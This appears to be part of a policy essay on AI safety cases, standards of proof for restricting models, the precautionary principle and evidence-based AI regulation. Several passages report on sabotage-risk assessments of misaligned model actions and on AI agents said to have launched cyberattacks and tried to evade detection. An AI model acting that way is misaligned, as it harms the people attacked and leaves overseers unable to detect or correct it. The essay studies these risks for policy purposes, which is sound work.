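America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims to keep the cancer risk that a reactor poses to its neighbours below 0.1% of their cancer risk from all other causes. (*Taking control* misdescribes this as a 0.1% chance of increasing cancer risks.) If 200 in every 100,000 people die of cancer each year, the reactor may add at most 0.2 deaths per 100,000. An engineer can calculate whether a design meets that limit and a critic can check the calculation, so evidence can support or refute the claim that a reactor is safe.

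Someone still has to choose what level of risk is acceptable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) objects that current AI frameworks leave this choice to technologists, who thereby decide how many deaths are tolerable. Google DeepMind has said that society, not the company, should decide which harms count as severe. The reviewers of its safety case replied that until society does so, the company must at least state the scale of harm its case covers. Otherwise, readers cannot tell what the company claims to have proved.

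Defining "safe enough" answers the logical objection, but in practice developers may still be unable to show that a very capable model meets any sensible limit.

### Would the demand amount to a ban?

A law that requires an adequate safety case prohibits any kind of system for which nobody can make one. Hardin (2026) reports in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* that Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed the superintelligence statement, denied that it was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Russell called it a request for adequate safety measures. For superintelligence, though, it would be a ban for now, because the methods needed to make an adequate safety case don't yet exist.

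Requiring developers to show that a model is safe would not ban AI outright, because they could probably show that a weak model lacks dangerous capabilities, or that a new model differs little from one with a good record. The requirement would stop more models as they became more capable, and its effect would depend on the limits that regulators chose. Buhl and colleagues think developers should not deploy sufficiently advanced systems until they can make an adequate safety case, and see that as a reason to invest in better methods.

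Supporters of such a rule have to justify the losses it would cause, including any medicines or other benefits that the prohibited systems would have brought. A condition of "broad scientific consensus" makes those losses hard to predict, since scientists can disagree for decades. With a numerical limit and a named agency, developers would at least know what they had to do.

### Who would check the authors?

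People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although it had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway". Feakins and colleagues warn that AI developers risk similar "paper safety" if they write a case only after building the model. They say that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, and that testing is only one step.

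One remedy is to have other people argue the opposite. Google DeepMind's reviewers began by trying to show that the system was not safe to deploy, and wrote three counter-cases against the main parts of the argument. This offsets the authors' bias with an opposite one, so someone neutral still has to decide between the two sides.

The reviewer could be a regulator, if it has the expertise. The review took six people about one day a week for three months, or roughly four months of one person's work. At that rate, an agency could review 20 models a year with about seven full-time staff. Even if a thorough review took five times as much work, the agency would need only about 35. Finding people who understand the models would be harder than paying them, and companies that release models every few months would resent a three-month wait. Buhl and colleagues add that because reviews depend on judgement,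 regulators could favour industry. They suggest that regulators use what they learn from early cases to write fixed rules for later models of similar ability, since outsiders can check fixed rules more easily.

AI could also make safety cases less informative. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that a safety case written by AI may look coherent even though nobody involved understands it. They propose requiring the person who approves a system to show that they can explain the case, challenge it and predict what would change its conclusion. The researchers have designed tests for this but have not yet tried them on anyone.

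### Cases produced by late 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute began researching safety cases in 2024. Its researchers have since produced templates and sketches, including one for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks and one for a control argument. These show what a safety case might contain but don't conclude that any particular model is safe.

Anthropic has gone furthest in trying to show that models already in use are safe. It released Bowman, Wagner and colleagues' *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) as practice for duties its policy might later impose. They found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that its models' misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. Anthropic published an internal review and one by METR alongside the report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers a later report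 on Claude Opus 4.6, found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly but could improve some of the analysis. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It probably would not have done so if it only wanted the reports to be reassuring, but the models could stay in use under either rating.

None of these cases had to persuade a regulator that could refuse permission. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) proposes that companies commit in their policies to making a safety case at set stages of development and deployment, and to adding safeguards when the case is weak. Safety cases would also help businesses that build on the models. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tested their method on an imaginary robot maker that wanted an AI agent to write its code. They had to adapt Google DeepMind's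 case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because developers do not give customers safety cases for the models they sell.

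## How strong should the evidence be before a model is restricted?

When a model lacks an adequate safety case, someone still has to decide whether to restrict it. Criminal courts require stronger proof than civil courts because most people think convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. The right standard of proof for restricting a model likewise depends on how much harm would come from restricting a safe model and from leaving a dangerous one unrestricted.

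### The expected-loss rule

Suppose that restricting a model costs society C, mostly in benefits its users lose, and prevents a harm H that would otherwise happen with probability p. Releasing the model then has an expected cost of p × H, while restricting it costs C for certain. Restriction is cheaper when

p > C/H

If restricting a model would cost $1 billion and the harm it might cause would cost $100 billion, a 1% probability of that harm is enough to justify the restriction. A regulator who acts on probabilities that low will often restrict harmless models. If the harm would cost only $2 billion, the probability has to exceed 50%, which is the civil courts' "more likely than not" standard. The *Ethyl* court reasoned similarly when it held that danger depends on both the probability of a harm and its severity.

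This calculation holds only if restriction prevents all of the harm. If it prevents only a fraction e, perhaps because attackers can turn to another model, the condition becomes p > C/(e × H). If e is one fifth, the minimum p rises from 1% to 5%.

A restriction also costs more the longer it lasts. If a model is worth $500 million a month to its users, a two-month delay costs $1 billion, but a year's delay costs $6 billion and is justified only if the probability of harm is at least 6%. A restriction can also affect more people than intended. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* describes how the US government ordered Anthropic in 2026 to cut off foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within hours, the company had disabled both models for every customer.

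Waiting may provide information. Suppose the probability p that a model is dangerous is only 0.5%, too low to justify a permanent restriction, but a one-month trial would show for certain whether it is. The delay would cost $100 million.

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Release now | 0.5% of $100 billion = $500 million |
| Restrict permanently | $1 billion |
| Wait for the trial, then restrict only a dangerous model | $100 million + 0.5% of $1 billion = $105 million |

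Waiting is by far the cheapest choice. Even an imperfect trial would justify the delay if it caught just over a fifth of dangerous models and raised no false alarms. But if the trial left everyone as uncertain as before, the $100 million would be wasted. Anthropic's experience with long biology studies suggests this can easily happen.

Releasing a model also provides evidence about how dangerous it is, much as Edsall thought in 1925 that only wide use of leaded gasoline would show how serious the hazard was. This is a reasonable way to learn about harms that start small and that the company can stop by withdrawing the model. It is a poor way to learn about irreversible harms, because a company can lift a restriction later but cannot recall downloaded weights or undo a pandemic.

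### Why a significance test does not give p

Scientists usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. In the hypothetical trial where 9 of 20 novices succeeded with a model's help and 6 of 20 without it, the difference is far from significant, because a gap at least that large would appear about half the time if the model made no difference.

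That does not mean there is a 50% chance that the model is harmless. To work out that chance, researchers also need to know how likely the result would be if the model did help, and how plausible it was beforehand that the model would help. Suppose they initially thought there was a 10% chance that the model raises novices' success rate from 30% to 45%, and a 90% chance that it leaves the rate at 30%. The result is about 2.7 times as likely if the model helps, so even though it is "non-significant", it should make them more worried, raising the 10% to about 23%.

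The 23% figure is the chance that the model helps novices in a laboratory. It is not the p in the expected-loss rule, because a catastrophe would also require someone to misuse that help and succeed.

In *Science for precautionary decision-making*, Grandjean wants researchers to estimate how large a harm could be, because people often misread a non-significant result as evidence of safety. In *Harmonizing Methods of Scientific Inference With the Precautionary Principle*, Adelman (2011) describes a related and common criticism that traditional statistical methods are biased against preventive rules. The criticism has some merit, because the 5% significance convention limits false alarms to the same rate whatever the stakes, even in the first example, where missing a real danger does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm.

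The convention does protect against flukes. A developer that runs 40 tests on a harmless model at the 5% significance level should expect about two alarming results by chance. That is a good reason to repeat a surprising test, but not to ignore the result until then.

### When experts disagree about p and H

There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate p, so estimates of it vary widely, as do estimates of H. One expert might put the probability at 0.1% and the harm at $10 billion, an expected loss of $10 million. Another might say 3% and $1 trillion, an expected loss of $30 billion. If restriction costs $1 billion, the first expert should favor releasing the model and the second should favor restricting it, and neither will think the decision is close.

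Casper and colleagues quote the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who consider it "not meaningful" to estimate the probability of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence because no past data exist to calibrate the predictions. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* accepts that such estimates can inform a decision but advises against relying on them alone. It adds that a numerical limit may encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates.

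These are good reasons to distrust a precise number, but a decision-maker who refuses to estimate still has to choose. Anyone who releases the model in the first example acts as though p were below 1%. If neither expert can refute the other, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. The lower estimate prevails if critics have to prove that the risk is high enough to justify a restriction, and the higher one does if the developer has to prove that it is not.

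### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for acting before anyone has proved harm. Under the weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This version is easy to reconcile with the expected-loss rule, under which a 1% chance of harm can justify a restriction, but it gives little guidance on how much evidence is enough.

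Strong versions of the precautionary principle require precaution and place the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity. Scientists and activists adopted a strong version in the 1998 Wingspread Statement. Taken literally, the strongest versions forbid an activity until someone shows that it is harmless, as Touart wanted for leaded gasoline.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the weak version of the precautionary principle but argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version forbids every option, because restrictions create risks too. For example, releasing Claude Mythos Preview to everyone could have helped attackers exploit the security flaws it found, while withholding it from everyone would have left defenders without its help in finding them. Nobody could have proved either choice harmless. Sunstein thinks the strong version seems to give guidance only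 because people notice some risks and overlook others.

Defenders reply that this is a fault of narrow framing, and that a cost-benefit analysis would go equally wrong if it ignored the risks on one side. That is true, but regulators who consider the risks of every option need a way to compare them, and the strong principle does not provide one. Sunstein himself favours special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. His position is closer to the case for restricting AI, but it still requires some evidence that a catastrophe is plausible, since people can imagine one for almost any technology.

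### How often is precaution a false alarm?

The European Environment Agency, an EU body, has defended the precautionary principle for years. Its *More or less precaution?* attributes resistance to the principle partly to vested interests and partly to scientists who wait for very strong evidence. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the same agency, examines the common complaint that precaution leads to needless regulation.

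They searched the literature and interviewed experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks, and found 88 alleged false alarms. They accepted a case only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk was not real.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Destruction of the ozone layer |
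| Evidence unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in the United States, 1976 |

The other three false alarms concerned saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false alarms is "misplaced" and should not prevent justified precautions.

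Cox (2007) objected in *Regulatory False Positives* that the criteria in an earlier version of the study allowed a risk to count as "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, the researchers had treated cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, and disputed statistical associations as causes. Their list does include some odd verdicts, such as classifying monosodium glutamate, a food additive that regulators generally consider safe, as a real risk. A commentary published by Cambridge Network complains that the definition excludes most cases from the start and that "high confidence" is the researchers' own judgement. The definition excludes the MMR scare, in which the alarm was false and vaccination rates fell, because no regulator had restricted the vaccine.

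If all 32 unsettled risks turned out not to be real and regulators had acted on every one, 36 of the 88 cases, or 41%, would be false alarms. Even that figure would not be the error rate of precaution in general, because the cases came from people complaining about over-regulation. A mistaken ban can also go unnoticed, because nobody gains experience of using a banned product.

The swine flu case shows that acting on a warning can be reasonable even if it turns out to be a false alarm. In 1976 a new strain infected soldiers at a base in New Jersey, killing one. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population. The 1957 pandemic had killed about 70,000 Americans and cost $7 billion. If vaccination would have prevented a similar loss, a 2% chance of a pandemic was enough to justify the expense. No pandemic came. About 40 million people were vaccinated before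 the government stopped the program after reports of a rare nerve disease, which affected about one vaccinated person in 100,000 to 200,000. The government later paid $83 million in compensation. One adviser had proposed making the vaccine and stockpiling it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. This would have avoided most of the harm, but other officials thought distribution would then take too long.

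Some precautions do far more harm. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's nuclear phase-out caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year, mostly because coal plants replaced the lost electricity and polluted the air. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Precaution (Of A Sort) Without Principle* attributes "tens of thousands" of deaths to precautionary rules, but the German estimate is better evidence because the institute, a free-market group, is as committed to its side as the European agency is to the other. Even if false alarms are rare, a single one can do great harm, so their number alone can't determine how much precaution is right.

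### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments that act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

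Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that a United Nations panel restated the dilemma in July, warning that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. Bengio co-chairs the panel, so its warning is not independent confirmation. In September, *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* cited recent cases in which AI agents had launched cyberattacks and tried to evade detection, and called for immediate action.

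*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, demanded strong evidence, and the expected-loss rule partly supports that demand. A more burdensome restriction needs a higher probability of harm to justify it. But severity matters just as much, and a sufficiently severe harm can justify a burdensome policy on modest evidence. The article also called for research into marginal risk and for a "blueprint" that matches policy responses to different conditions.

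Casper and colleagues replied that the article's milestones were too vague for anyone to know when researchers had met them. They also distinguished substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how developers work. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these help to produce the missing evidence.

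Casper and colleagues list 15 measures for producing evidence about AI risks, including registering models, reporting risk assessments and incidents, commissioning outside assessments, and protecting whistleblowers. They counted nine fully in place in the European Union in February 2025 and only one in the United States, although California has since required some. Without such rules, companies may avoid creating evidence. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a design fault could later help the other side win a lawsuit.

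The argument for process rules is strong. In the example with a 0.5% chance of danger, a conclusive trial would be worth up to $495 million, even though the danger is too unlikely to justify a permanent restriction. But some process rules are a much heavier burden than others. Registration asks little of developers, whereas a compulsory outside assessment before release can delay a model for months if few evaluators are qualified. The assessment then acts as a temporary restriction and needs a stronger justification. Casper and colleagues also consider the objection that disclosure could lead to stricter laws later. They reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

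The version of the article published in *Science* in July 2025 recommended that governments encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release and protect outside researchers. It also acknowledged that tobacco companies had used inconclusive studies to prevent regulation. By then the two groups largely agreed on the value of rules that produce evidence.

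### Should critics have to show marginal risk first?

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in December 2024 that lawmakers should depart from existing regulation only once they understand what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. He objected that the debate still relied on hypotheticals.

Marginal risk is the right quantity to estimate, because restricting a model does no good if the same harm would happen anyway. But a decision-maker who counts only the marginal risk should also count only the marginal benefit, since users lose little from a restriction when similar models exist. Suppose a rival's model already offers 90% of a new model's benefits and creates 90% of its danger. Restricting the new model then prevents only a tenth of the harm, but users lose only a tenth of the benefits, so the probability required to justify the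 restriction is still 1%.

Requiring someone to demonstrate marginal risk before any new rule also puts the burden of proof on critics, who may be unable to meet it. Even the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues left the size of the effect uncertain, and its results came too late for the newest models.

### Resilience, and what the sides agree on

In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which relies less on estimates of p. They expect AI to be transformative and its abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects on society. They also expect very capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want governments to put much more effort into resilience, society's ability to withstand attacks and failures, which they call the most neglected defence.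 They criticise people who defend existing institutions for their own sake. Their example is resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers.

Better software security or screening of DNA orders reduces the harm from an attack whether or not the attacker used AI. Governments can therefore justify many of these measures without deciding whether a particular model is dangerous. But these measures take time to put in place, and restricting a model can provide that time, as Anthropic intended when it limited access to Mythos Preview.

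Kapoor and colleagues also plan to test regularly whether AI can do open-ended research, to get early warning if it begins to improve itself. They agree on this with people who expect superintelligence soon. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) had already brought together sceptics and the creators of a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Both groups support transparency from developers, independent audits, more government capacity to track AI, and measures to prevent AI from improving itself without monitoring.

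Both sides also see merit in agreeing on responses beforehand. The AI policy newsletter Transformer points out that the 2024 article's blueprint closely resembles an "if-then commitment", which requires a developer to have certain safeguards if its model has a certain capability. Sceptics lose little by accepting one, because the safeguards are never required if the capability never appears. Transformer favours making developers write and follow such commitments now, since passing a law after a model has the capability might take another two years.

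The sides have not agreed on what should happen when tests cannot show whether the "if" has been met. The expected-loss rule suggests that the answer should depend on the response being considered. Suppose H is $100 billion, and filters and monitoring would cost $200 million and prevent half the harm. A probability above 0.4% would justify them. A year's delay that cost $6 billion and prevented all the harm would be justified only above 6%. At a probability of 2%, the developer should use the filters and monitoring even though nobody has shown that the model is dangerous, but should not delay the release.
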